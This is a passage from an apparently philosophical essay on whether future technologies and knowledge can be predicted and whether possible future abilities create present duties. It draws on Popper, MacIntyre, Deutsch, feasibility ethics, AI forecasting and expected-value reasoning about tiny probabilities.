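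Forecasters who had expected fast progress were therefore still too pessimistic about this. But earlier in the same year, the group had found that its predictions were too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that measurable trends had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75 per cent. The November forecast also depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

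The 0.4 per cent forecast runs until 2043, and the events that Lifland and colleagues expect would not by themselves refute it, because transformative AGI also requires cheap robots and a vast supply of chips and power. If the first three steps in the table are certain to succeed, multiplying the probabilities of the remaining seven gives 10 per cent, which is 26 times the original figure but still low. Justifying a much higher estimate requires arguing that AI better than the best human experts would also speed up the work on robots, chips and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this for computer hardware and were pessimistic, because they thought the physics of semiconductors left little room for improvement. METR's estimate is about AI research, so it doesn't establish how fast factories can be built.

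## If future knowledge cannot be predicted, what follows about what is possible?

People have a mixed record at forecasting technology, and the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that one part of it, predicting future knowledge, is impossible. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that we cannot predict the future course of history. He was attacking historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict humanity's future. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he thought the argument refuted Marxism, which predicts that worsening crises will end capitalism and socialism will replace it.

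If Popper was right, the argument from unknown future methods has a true first premise, because a method is a kind of knowledge. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, a 2021 blog post that criticises attempts to plan for the very distant future, quotes his argument in full. Its core is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
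2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper called the second step decisive. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

### What Popper's argument rules out

That sentence is close to a tautology, since anything we already know today can't be something we will first learn tomorrow. But we can know that someone will answer a question without knowing what the answer will be. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, nobody knew the full sequence of human DNA, yet they planned to have it within fifteen years and announced its completion in 2003. Comte likewise didn't know the distance to any star, but he correctly expected astronomers to measure one.

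*Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that Popper didn't regard the short argument as a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere the stronger claim that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published that proof in 1982 and credited the technique to Turing.

No machine can predict all its own answers, although it may predict many of them correctly. Suppose a machine is instructed to predict whether it will print "yes" or "no" at noon, and then to print the other word. Its prediction will be wrong whichever word it chose. A second machine could predict what the first will print, as long as it kept the prediction to itself. As far as we know, humanity has no such outside observer, which is why Popper could apply a result about self-prediction to history.

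Popper also limited his conclusion. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under given conditions, and he denied only that anyone can predict developments to the extent that new knowledge will affect them. His admirers have often left out this limit. Routledge, the book's publisher, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as writing that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". That claim is hard to reconcile with Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computers and communications, most of which came true. A forecaster can expect computers to become cheaper without knowing how engineers will make them so.

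The 2021 blog post sides with Popper against Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel had argued that forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI differs only in degree from forecasting the climate of 2100. The post replies that climate scientists rely on laws that hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters extend trends that do not continue forever. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but a small child's growth rate can't be used to predict the child's height at fifty.

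The distinction is sound, but it separates the two cases less neatly than the post suggests. The climate of 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which in turn depends on inventions nobody has made yet. A trend can also be good evidence while it lasts. The post gave, as one example of misplaced faith in trends, the idea that each new language model was a step towards superintelligence, but the models kept improving rapidly for the next five years.

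Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, separates rough predictions from detailed ones in the social sciences. A sociologist may be able to say roughly how a neighbourhood will develop, sometimes by simulating it, but isn't expected to say exactly what an organisation will do on a given day. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, two kinds of people move about a grid, each wanting only to avoid having too many neighbours of the other kind. Separate districts form even when everyone is fairly tolerant. This is hard to deduce from the rules, but a computer can run the model faster than people move house. Simulation is less help with predicting future knowledge, because anyone who simulated the physicists of 2100 closely enough to read their papers would have produced those papers today.

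### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires the concept. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as the first of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre finds in human affairs.

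Many past predictions seem to be counterexamples to the claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted. BBVA OpenMind quotes the English clergyman Francis Godwin, who wrote in a book published in 1638 that people would see "men to flie from place to place in the ayre". MacIntyre considers similar cases, including Jules Verne and the myth of Icarus. He replies that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine was a new idea but not a radically new one. He adds that Verne foretold aircraft without having rational grounds for a prediction.

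The first reply is a large concession. People who argue about whether X is possible can already describe X, so it is rarely a radically new concept in MacIntyre's sense. They lack only the method. Godwin could describe flight but not an aerofoil. A Stone Age speaker could likewise have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without inventing anything. Even if he describes the wheel, he has invented only its design. He still has to make a disc that is round enough and fit it to an axle so that it turns freely, which might well take ten years.

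Another of MacIntyre's examples shows that whether an action can be predicted depends on how it is described. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If he is told that his brother faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

MacIntyre also argues that logic makes the future of mathematics unpredictable. He considers a program that identifies some of the open questions in, say, number theory that mathematicians will settle within ten years. He says that such a program would have to contain a general procedure for telling which formulas have proofs, and Church proved that none exists. But Church ruled out a procedure that works for every formula, and MacIntyre's program has to identify only some. It could do so by choosing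 a 200-digit number at random. Very probably nobody has checked whether that number is prime, and known methods would settle the question in seconds, so the program can safely predict that mathematicians will answer it as soon as anyone cares to. Predicting a deep theorem is far harder, but Church's result doesn't show that it is impossible.

MacIntyre had argued more broadly in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists can never construct scientific explanations, because these require a kind of predictability that social life lacks. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), Charles Taylor agreed with much of this but attributed the unpredictability instead to the way people's understanding of themselves helps make events what they are. For technology, this means that even with a perfect forecast of what engineers will know in 2200, we wouldn't know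 what people will want to build by then.

### Why the argument undermines promises too

If nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, then we cannot predict that no one will ever find a way to do X, unless we can cite a proof or a law of nature that rules it out. We also cannot predict that someone will find a way.

| Claim | What it assumes about future knowledge |
|---|---|
| "X would break this law of nature, so nobody can do it." | That the law will survive |
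| "Nobody will ever find a way to do X." | That every future method will fail |
| "Somebody will find a way sooner or later." | That some future method will succeed |
| "Physicists will find that this law is false." | That a particular discovery will be made |
| "For all we know, there is a way to do X." | Nothing |

Defenders of unknown future methods often begin with the last claim and end with the third, as Cortese did. The fourth claim deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Physics does change, but anyone who says it will change in a particular direction is claiming to know future physics. People often imply such knowledge when they are told that a perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy and reply that physics changes.

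Experts make confident promises as well as denials. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He had some reason for optimism, since people had already caused fusion on Earth with the hydrogen bomb. Twenty years later, nobody had got useful power from a fusion device.

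Bhabha at least gave a date, so events could prove him wrong. Popper objected to promises that events could never prove wrong. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, he criticised what he called "promissory materialism". Its supporters admit that they can't yet explain thoughts and feelings in terms of the brain, but promise that researchers will do so one day. Popper complained that this was a prophecy about the results of future research, made without argument. The promise has no deadline, so if researchers fail this century, its supporters can still say that they will succeed in the next.

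The complaint doesn't show that materialism is false, and it applies equally to anyone who declares that brain researchers will never succeed. Materialists can also answer it by giving reasons to expect success, for example that biologists overcame similar doubts about whether chemistry could explain heredity. That argument relies on a track record, which one can check for the selection effects found in other lists of successes.

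In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper describes a purer case, though he doesn't connect it with materialism. As a young man in Vienna he was apprenticed to a cabinetmaker named Adalbert Pösch, who had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine. People say you can't make one, Pösch told him, "but once it's been made they'll talk different". That is true, but Pösch could have said the same about any machine, and no number of failed models would have obliged him to take it back.

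### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch thinks we can know something about methods that nobody has found. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, holds that if no law of nature forbids a task, people with the right knowledge could perform it as accurately as they like, short of perfection. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a task, but nobody ever performs it well.
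2. This may be an accident. Perhaps nobody ever wants to.
3. Otherwise there is some obstacle. If people merely lack the knowledge or the wealth, the obstacle is a local one, and the task is still possible.
4. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, then the statement that it must remain is itself a law of nature.
5. But we supposed that no law forbids the task, so there is no such obstacle.

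The argument is valid, but only because its fourth step counts every permanent obstacle as a law. Hossenfelder's detector for single gravitons would collapse into a black hole before it became sensitive enough. If nobody could ever get round that problem, the detector would count as forbidden by law. Deutsch's principle therefore implies less about how much people will achieve than it first appears to. It mainly implies that if people can never do something, the reason is a law of nature.

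It also leads him to set a high standard for what each side in a dispute must show. He says that several such disputes, about quantum computers, controlled fusion, immortality and machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, have been "more about the participants' intuitions than science".

A valid argument that a task is impossible, he says, must ultimately rest on a law of nature. For example, a perpetual motion machine won't run because its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and also because the machine would violate a conservation law. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who understood only the first might spend years improving the axle. The second applies to every perpetual motion machine, whatever its axle and even if it has none.

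Deutsch makes the same demand of people who claim that a task is possible. Physicists normally state a law as a rule for working out what will happen from a given starting point. They can use such a rule to show that no starting point leads to a certain result, for instance because it would violate conservation of energy. To show that a result can be achieved, they generally have to describe a starting point that leads to it, which means designing the device. So a person who calls a task possible before anyone has a design must be relying, knowingly or not, on a principle that tasks of this kind are possible.

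Deutsch proposes several such principles. One is that any network of possible tasks is a possible task, provided that each stage's output is suitable for the next. If people can turn ore into metal and metal into wire, they can turn ore into wire, even if nobody has yet built the factory. Another is that one can copy information from any medium that stores it to any other with enough room. These principles allow us to call a task possible before anyone has done it, but they are claims about nature and need support like any others. Deutsch says that they may be false, and that the first may hold only approximately.

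### Three ways the principle can disappoint

People who quote Deutsch's principle tend to say that since no law forbids X, we will be able to do X once we know how. But they usually know only that no law they have heard of forbids X. Concluding from this that no law forbids X is the same kind of inference as concluding that no method for doing X exists because none is known.

An episode in quantum physics shows how easily this goes wrong. In the early 1980s Nick Herbert proposed a way to send signals faster than light, which relied on a device that could make perfect copies of any photon. No well-known result forbade the copying. But in 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that quantum mechanics rules it out. Write 0 and 1 for two states of a photon. A perfect copier would turn 0 into the pair 00, and 1 into the pair 11. Quantum mechanics also allows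 a combined state, (0 + 1)/√2, and requires any device to treat the parts of a combination separately. The copier would therefore produce

(00 + 11)/√2,

whereas two true copies would be

(0 + 1)/√2 × (0 + 1)/√2 = (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2.

These are different states, so no such copier can exist. The law behind the proof was more than fifty years old, but hardly anyone had noticed that this followed from it.

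Resources are another difficulty. Deutsch separates a task from what he calls its pharaonic version, after the pharaoh in the Bible who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. The pharaonic version includes obtaining everything the task requires from what occurs naturally. Take his example of turning hydrogen into gold. To make a mass M of gold from a smaller mass m of hydrogen, one must supply at least

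E = (M − m)c²

of energy. For a kilogram of gold from a gram of hydrogen, this is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what all the world's power stations generate in seven hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour it would cost 2.5 billion dollars, and Deutsch presumes that no real device could come close to the minimum. The task is possible in his sense, but it's hard to imagine who would pay for it.

Some tasks can also be done only for a limited time. Deutsch notes that a task may need conditions that existed in the early universe and that nobody could recreate today. Travel to distant galaxies is a more familiar case. If the universe keeps expanding as cosmologists expect, most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for a ship leaving now to reach, even at almost the speed of light. Knowledge that would have been enough to reach them ten billion years ago would no longer be enough.

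Finally, people may never find the knowledge they need. A safe might open only when someone enters the right string of 128 randomly chosen zeros and ones. No law of nature prevents anyone from typing that string, and it would fit on a slip of paper. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Opening the safe is possible given the right knowledge, but knowing this is no practical help in opening it.

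None of this contradicts Deutsch's principle, which is a claim about what the laws of nature permit. People misuse it only when they treat it as a forecast.

### Is imagination the only limit?

Calude and Svozil (2012) make a much bolder claim in *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, writing that fundamental limits "arise only from our limited imagination and fantasy". They point out that physicists have made gold from mercury and doctors can cure bubonic plague, both of which would have sounded like quackery not long ago. They also speculate about faster-than-light travel and computers that do what Turing proved no program can do.

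One of their examples is an imaginary computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on. Since

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

it would complete infinitely many steps in one second. It could find out whether any program halts by simply running it. But its 144th step would have to take less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which is shorter than any interval to which present physics gives a clear meaning. Calude and Svozil themselves report that the machine would need infinitely much room to work in, and they leave open whether there is any.

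Their main evidence is that some quantum events seem to be truly random. A device that records such events would produce a sequence of zeros and ones that no program could generate. They describe this as getting past Turing's barrier, and in one sense it is. But the task Turing proved impossible is determining which programs halt. That requires one particular sequence of answers, which a random device has no tendency to produce. They have replaced this task with the easier one of producing any sequence that no program could generate.

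The halting problem is a good counterexample to Calude and Svozil's thesis. Anyone can imagine a program that correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever" for every possible program, and programmers would love to have one. It can't be written because its existence would lead to a contradiction, not because people lack imagination. Calude and Svozil are right, though, that poor imagination limits what people try.

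### Evidence that comes before a method

People sometimes have good evidence that a task is possible long before they know how to do it. The most convincing evidence is often a natural example. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, so no law of nature prevented it. But, as Newcomb pointed out, they didn't show that a machine could carry a man.

Radioactivity was similar evidence for atomic power. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium continuously gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour. Atoms therefore contained a huge store of energy and could release it. But heating, cooling or squeezing the radium made no noticeable difference to the rate, so the discovery gave no clue how to release the energy faster or on demand. When Rutherford called atomic power moonshine thirty years later, he knew about the energy in radium but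 doubted that people could control its release.

Even when a process occurs in nature, nature's method may be useless to engineers. The Sun gets its energy from fusion, so fusion is possible. But the Sun holds its fuel together with the gravity of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas, and its core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. A power station needs a different way to confine its fuel and a much faster reaction.

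Disputes over natural examples therefore tend to be about how similar the two tasks are. Deutsch describes the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as a programmable constructor because it builds a different protein when given different RNA. Supporters of Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular assemblers have used ribosomes as evidence that molecule-sized machines can build things to order. The chemist Richard Smalley answered that this kind of machinery works in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Ribosomes show that a programmable molecular machine is possible, but not how wide a range of products such a machine could make.

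The lack of a known natural example is weak evidence of impossibility, because nobody has seen most of nature. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained less uranium-235 than normal. They concluded that a chain reaction had taken place in the ore about two billion years ago, when natural uranium was richer in that isotope. Fermi could not have known this when he gave the chain reaction a ten per cent chance.

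A theoretical design can also help show that something is possible before anyone can build it. In 1948 John von Neumann considered how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. The machine would need a description of what to build, but a complete description seemed to require a description of itself, and so on without end. His solution was to use the description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions for building the new body, then copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy inside. Nobody had such a machine, and the structure of DNA was still unknown. Biologists later found that cells use their DNA in both ways. Organisms had already shown that self-reproduction was possible, but von Neumann added an outline of how it could work that didn't depend on the chemistry of living things.

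Quantum computers had no natural example to point to, so the design mattered more. The physicist Rolf Landauer doubted in the 1990s that they would ever be useful, because small errors would build up and ruin the calculation. Ordinary computers can guard against errors by copying each bit and taking a majority vote, but the proof against copying quantum states seemed to exclude this. In 1995 Peter Shor found a way to spread the information in one qubit over nine, so that one can detect and undo an error without copying anything. Others soon proved that if the error rate p of each operation is below some threshold q, repeating the protection k times reduces it to about

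q (p/q)^(2^k).

With a threshold of one in 1,000 and an error rate of one in 10,000, three rounds bring the rate down to one in 100 billion. If each round replaces one qubit with seven, three rounds require 343 physical qubits for every protected one. The theorem assumes that errors in different places are largely independent, so it didn't guarantee that a machine would work. But it replaced the vague question of whether errors would always ruin a computation with specific questions about error rates, which experimenters could measure. In 2024 researchers at Google reported that errors fell by about half each time they enlarged the protecting code.

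Mathematicians can go further and prove that a method exists without having any idea what it is. In 1948 Claude Shannon considered messages sent over a line that flips each bit with probability p. He showed that for every rate below

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

there is a code that makes errors as rare as one likes. If the line flips 11 per cent of the bits, C is about one half, so nearly 500 bits of message can travel almost perfectly in every 1,000 bits sent.

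Shannon proved that such a code exists without constructing one. He imagined choosing a code at random and calculated the average number of errors over all possible choices. The average was tiny for long messages, and at least one code must do as well as the average. A code picked this way would be useless in practice, because the receiver would have to compare each incoming block with about 2⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. In the same work, Shannon showed that no code can make errors this rare above the rate C. Engineers thus knew in 1948 what future codes could and couldn't do, though they had no practical codes that came close to the limit until 1993.

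John Nash proved something similar about Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One player always wins, so one of them must have a winning strategy. If the second player had it, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win as well, which is a contradiction. The first player therefore has a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't identify any good moves.

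Yudkowsky and others have also used games in a popular argument about superhuman AI. A beginner can't foresee a chess champion's moves, or the beginner would play as well as the champion, but can still expect to lose. Similarly, they argue, we should expect a much more intelligent system to reach its goals even if we can't say how. This is correct about prediction, since we can know a result without knowing the method. But the champion wins because chess positions usually offer the stronger player some way to win. The same champion could only draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses, and couldn't win at chess with a bare king against a king and queen. To apply the analogy to a task, we have to know that the task is more like ordinary chess than like these cases. No AI system, however strong, will beat OpenAI's lower bound for the Fourier transform with a linear circuit. The strength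 of a system is a good reason to expect that a method will be found if one exists, but it isn't evidence that one does.

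## Does a possible future ability make what we ought to do the deciding question?

Cortese thinks that "nobody can build it" may be the weakest objection to a technology. He thinks the serious questions are whether the technology would be safe and whether using it would be right. This is the argument from ability to duty, and at its best it goes something like this:

1. We cannot rule out that people will one day be able to do X.
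2. Once they are able to do it, the only question left will be whether they should.
3. What we study and value today will affect which abilities people gain and how they use them.
4. So we should ask now whether people ought to do X, and the answer decides what we should do about X.

The first premise is true of almost everything that no proof or known law excludes, so we can't use it to decide which abilities deserve attention. The second is nearly true by definition, since "should we?" covers the costs, the risks and who bears them. The third is plausible too, because the diseases people can cure in 2060 will depend partly on which research somebody pays for now.

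A possible future ability doesn't by itself make what we ought to do the deciding question. Which question decides a dispute depends on which answer is in doubt. Almost everyone would welcome a machine that made energy from nothing, but their agreement settles nothing because nobody can build one. Governments are plainly able to execute people, so the dispute over capital punishment is about whether they should.

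### What a present inability leaves standing

In 1839 the French surgeon Alfred Velpeau wrote that avoiding pain in operations was a chimera that nobody should still pursue. The chemist Humphry Davy had published the suggestion in 1800 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery, but surgeons had not acted on it. In 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, used ether to put a patient to sleep, and a surgeon then cut a tumour from the patient's neck.

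The argument from ability to duty is at least right that being unable to do something does not refute the claim that we ought to do it if we could. Suppose a critic had told Velpeau that surgeons ought to operate painlessly if they could. Velpeau could not have refuted this by replying that they couldn't.

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, separates the question of whether someone ought to bring about an outcome if it is feasible from the question of whether they ought to bring it about given the obstacles they actually face. He thinks the first is worth asking even when the answer to the second is no. People who know what they would choose without the obstacles can pick the best remaining option. Before anaesthesia arrived in 1846, for example, surgeons limited pain by working fast. People who know this are also ready if the obstacles disappear, and more likely to notice steps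 that would remove them. Surgeons who believed Velpeau's claim that painless surgery was impossible had no reason to look for such steps.

Verdicts like his often determine what people are willing to discuss. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, argues that we should be wary of using them that way because people are so bad at making them. They call something infeasible because it is unlikely, or because they think it is wrong. Or they judge one version of a proposal infeasible and dismiss all the others. For example, a carbon-neutral economy looks infeasible to someone who has assumed that petrol must stay cheap.

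### Whose ability, and at what time?

Most philosophers accept some form of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. To apply the principle, we have to say who can do what, and when. On Gilabert's definition, an agent has the power to bring about an outcome in given circumstances if the agent is able to try and the outcome would occur if they did.

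In "we may one day be able to do X, so we ought to do X", the first "we" refers to our successors and the second to people alive now. If anyone has a duty to do X, it will be our successors, since they are the ones who may be able to do it. People alive now can only have duties to do what they can do, such as paying for research or leaving certain things undamaged.

The early history of penicillin shows how closely our duties depend on our abilities. In February 1941, doctors in Oxford gave the drug to Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection. He improved for several days, but the supply ran out and he died in March. His doctors had no duty to keep giving him a drug they didn't have, but they and the people who could build factories had a very strong reason to make more of it.

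Sometimes an inability is the agent's own fault. In Southwood's example, someone burns your first edition of Newton's *Principia* and then can't return it. Excusing them for that reason would be odd, and the principle doesn't require us to if we specify when each duty applies. They had a duty to keep the book safe before the fire, and they have a duty to make amends afterwards.

A harder dispute is about people who are able to do something but can't bring themselves to do it. The philosopher David Estlund argues that this is no excuse, because a man too selfish to carry his litter to a bin still ought to do it. On his view, "ought" may imply "can do", but it doesn't imply "can will". Gilabert replies that the litterer merely won't do it. Someone with a severe phobia is a better example of a person who can't will an action, and Estlund allows that phobias may cancel a duty. Gilabert adds that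 nobody can do a thing intentionally without willing it, so if "ought" implies "can do", it also implies "can will".

I think Gilabert is right about intentional action, but Estlund's warning is still good, because people often say "can't" when they mean "won't". Governments that refuse to buy an existing cure still have a duty to supply it, but that duty lapses for the time being if nobody knows how to make the cure.

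In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, Southwood considers why moral demands that nobody can meet seem both false and true. He suggests that we use such claims both to decide what to do and to criticise people. A demand that someone can't meet doesn't help them decide what to do, but it may still be a fair basis for criticising them. Neither use supports the argument from ability to duty, because a person who has no idea how to do X can't settle on doing it, and we could hardly blame anyone in 1800 for failing to use penicillin.

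### How likely does success have to be?

Philosophers disagree about what feasibility is. On one account, something is feasible if people can achieve it without excessive cost. Southwood objects that "it would be terribly expensive" and "it can't be done" are different claims, and that a costly option may still be the best one available.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for someone if they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. This explains why it is feasible for Australia to invade Tuvalu, although it certainly won't. But the account has trouble with phobias. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps is so terrified of jellyfish that he can't try to save a drowning man. Phelps would succeed if he tried, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible even though he can't attempt it.

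David Wiens instead holds that an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it from where they are with the money, technology, institutions and motivation they now have. Southwood points out that this necessary condition can't also be sufficient, because a person with enough cash for ten tickets has the resources to win ten lotteries in one day, yet winning all ten isn't feasible.

The two accounts differ when knowledge is the only thing missing. Opening the safe with the random 128-digit combination seems to pass Wiens's test, unless we count the combination as a resource. It fails Brennan and Southwood's test, since someone who tried would almost certainly type the wrong string. For most technologies that depend on an unknown method, people are in the same position as the person in front of the safe, except that they also don't know whether a working method exists.

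Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguished a yes-or-no sense of "feasible" from one that comes in degrees in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Logic and the laws of nature impose hard constraints, and a demand that conflicts with one of these is void. Culture, politics and economics impose soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out. Daniel Guillery rejects the attempts so far to define the yes-or-no sense, including theirs.

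A low probability of success doesn't by itself cancel a duty. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You have only one chance in 52, but you obviously have a duty to try, because you lose nothing by trying. If each draw killed ten strangers, the duty would be much less clear, even with the same chance of success.

So we have to weigh the degree of feasibility against other considerations. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith suggested that an act's being more feasible than another counts in its favour. Southwood objects with the case of a dictatorship choosing between two genocides, one slightly easier to carry out than the other. Surely the regime has no reason, however weak, to choose the easier one. I think the objection succeeds and also shows how to repair the proposal. Probability should multiply the value of an outcome instead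 of adding to it. Better odds then make an attempt at a good outcome more worthwhile and an attempt at a terrible one worse.

### Duties to become able

Gilabert's most useful idea here is the dynamic duty, a duty to change circumstances so that something good becomes achievable, or closer to achievable. Workers who had no vote couldn't pass laws on pay and safety, but they could campaign for the vote and then use it. Gilabert counts ignorance as a soft constraint, so people may also have duties to find things out.

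He illustrates the idea with a choice between two paths. From where we are now, we can reach Q or S. S is better than Q, but the best outcome, R, is accessible only from Q. Suppose S is worth 60, Q is worth 40 and R is worth 100, and let r be the probability that Q leads on to R. Choosing Q is then worth

40(1 − r) + 100r = 40 + 60r,

which beats 60 only if r is more than one third. At r = 0.5, Q is worth 70 and is the better choice. But Gilabert also warns that Q may lead to a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000, a 1 per cent chance of it (taken from the cases in which we would have stayed at Q) brings Q down to 59.6, and S is better again.

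The argument from ability to duty leaves out r. Its defenders note that nobody has shown R to be unattainable, and infer that we should take the path towards it.

"Ought implies can" also applies to dynamic duties. Someone has a duty to bring an ability closer only if something they can do would bring it closer. A monk in the year 1200 who wanted to cure infections could pray, study and tend a garden, but he could not have recognised any step as leading towards penicillin.

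### What an unknown method hides

If nobody knows how people will do X, nobody knows what it will require or what else it will cause. This affects whether we ought to do X as well as whether we can. Velpeau's contemporaries could have agreed that painless surgery would be a good thing, but they could not have decided whether a surgeon should use it on an ingrown toenail. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died under chloroform while having a toenail removed, and by later estimates the drug killed about one patient in 3,000. The risk was clearly worth taking for an amputation but may not have been for a toenail, and no one could have worked this out by thinking only about pain.

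Philosophers distinguish pro tanto judgments, which concern one reason for or against an act, from judgments that take everything into account. Gilabert's example is the view that it is unfair for people to earn less because they were born with less talent. If that is true, a government has a reason to top up their wages. But it would have to find out who is less talented, which might mean making people reveal it and labelling them inferior. That may be humiliating enough to outweigh the unfairness.

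Adding "without making matters worse" to the condition might avoid the problem, but every clause added to make the duty more acceptable also makes the condition harder to meet.

This objection has limits. We can reach a few overall verdicts before knowing what methods will be available, since no discovery about methods would make it right to exterminate humanity for fun. In other cases, the benefit may be so large that it would outweigh any side effects we can reasonably expect. But that judgment requires some idea of the likely side effects, and we have very little idea of them for a method nobody has conceived.

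Values may change as well. Blackford points out in *Destiny and Desire* that if many people radically enhanced themselves, they would alter the standards by which they later judged the decision. If a treatment left everyone who took it delighted to have done so, their delight would be poor evidence that they had chosen well, and our present distaste would be poor evidence that they had chosen badly. This is a reason to doubt that an answer settled before the treatment exists would last, which weakens the argument's third premise, though someone might equally take it as a reason to settle the question early.

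### How "if" turns into "then"

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, prompted much ethical writing about future abilities in the early 2000s. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complains that much of it moves from a mere possibility to an urgent demand. For example, a writer says that if people could halt ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. By the end of the discussion, the writer has dropped the "if", and anyone who doubts that the research will succeed seems to be condemning people to death.

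Nordmann's example is the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who said that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. The accusation of murder is Nordmann's own extension of this view. A doctor with a working drug is more likely to save someone than a researcher who only hopes to defeat ageing, though de Grey may be right that the lives saved would be equally valuable.

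Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people examined whether the trend was real before they argued about what to do. He also holds that ethical concern is in limited supply, so time spent on unlikely futures takes time away from present problems.

Suppose that using some future ability would give people a billion (10⁹) years of healthy life that they would not otherwise have. A research project today has a 0.001 chance of making the difference, assuming that the ability is attainable at all. Let p be the probability that it is attainable. The project's expected value, in years of healthy life, is

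10⁹ × p × 0.001 = 1,000,000p.

Suppose also that the same money would buy 100 years of healthy life if we gave it to an ordinary clinic.

| Probability that the ability is attainable | Expected value of the research | Compared with the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the "if" has disappeared) | 1,000,000 years | 10,000 times as good |
| 0.01 | 10,000 years | 100 times as good |
| 0.0001 | 100 years | Equal |
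| 0.000001 | 1 year | A hundredth as good |

The ability would be equally valuable in every row, and everyone could agree that people ought to use it if they had it. Whether to pay for the research still depends on p. A funder who can't tell whether p is 0.01 or one in a million doesn't know whether the project is worth paying for, and can't find out by further moral reflection.

Side effects can reduce the expected gain or turn it into a loss. Suppose the project also has a 0.0008 chance of leading somebody to misuse the ability, which would lose a billion years. With p at 0.01, the expected gain falls from 10,000 years to 2,000. If the chance of misuse is 0.0012, the project has an expected loss of 2,000 years. Nobody could estimate these chances to four decimal places for a method that doesn't exist.

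### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A defender of the research can always offset a small probability by supposing a larger gain. If p is one in a million but the ability is worth 10¹⁵ years instead of 10⁹, the project is again worth a million years. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer any chance of a large enough gain, however tiny the chance, to a modest gain that is certain.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* opens with a case of this sort. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the extremely distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, our descendants might use positronium to run happy minds forever. Anyone who decides only by multiplying probabilities by values will give to the second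 charity.

Refusing to do so has a price, as Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show. On your deathbed God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chances by only a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years, and the probability that it works is

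0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

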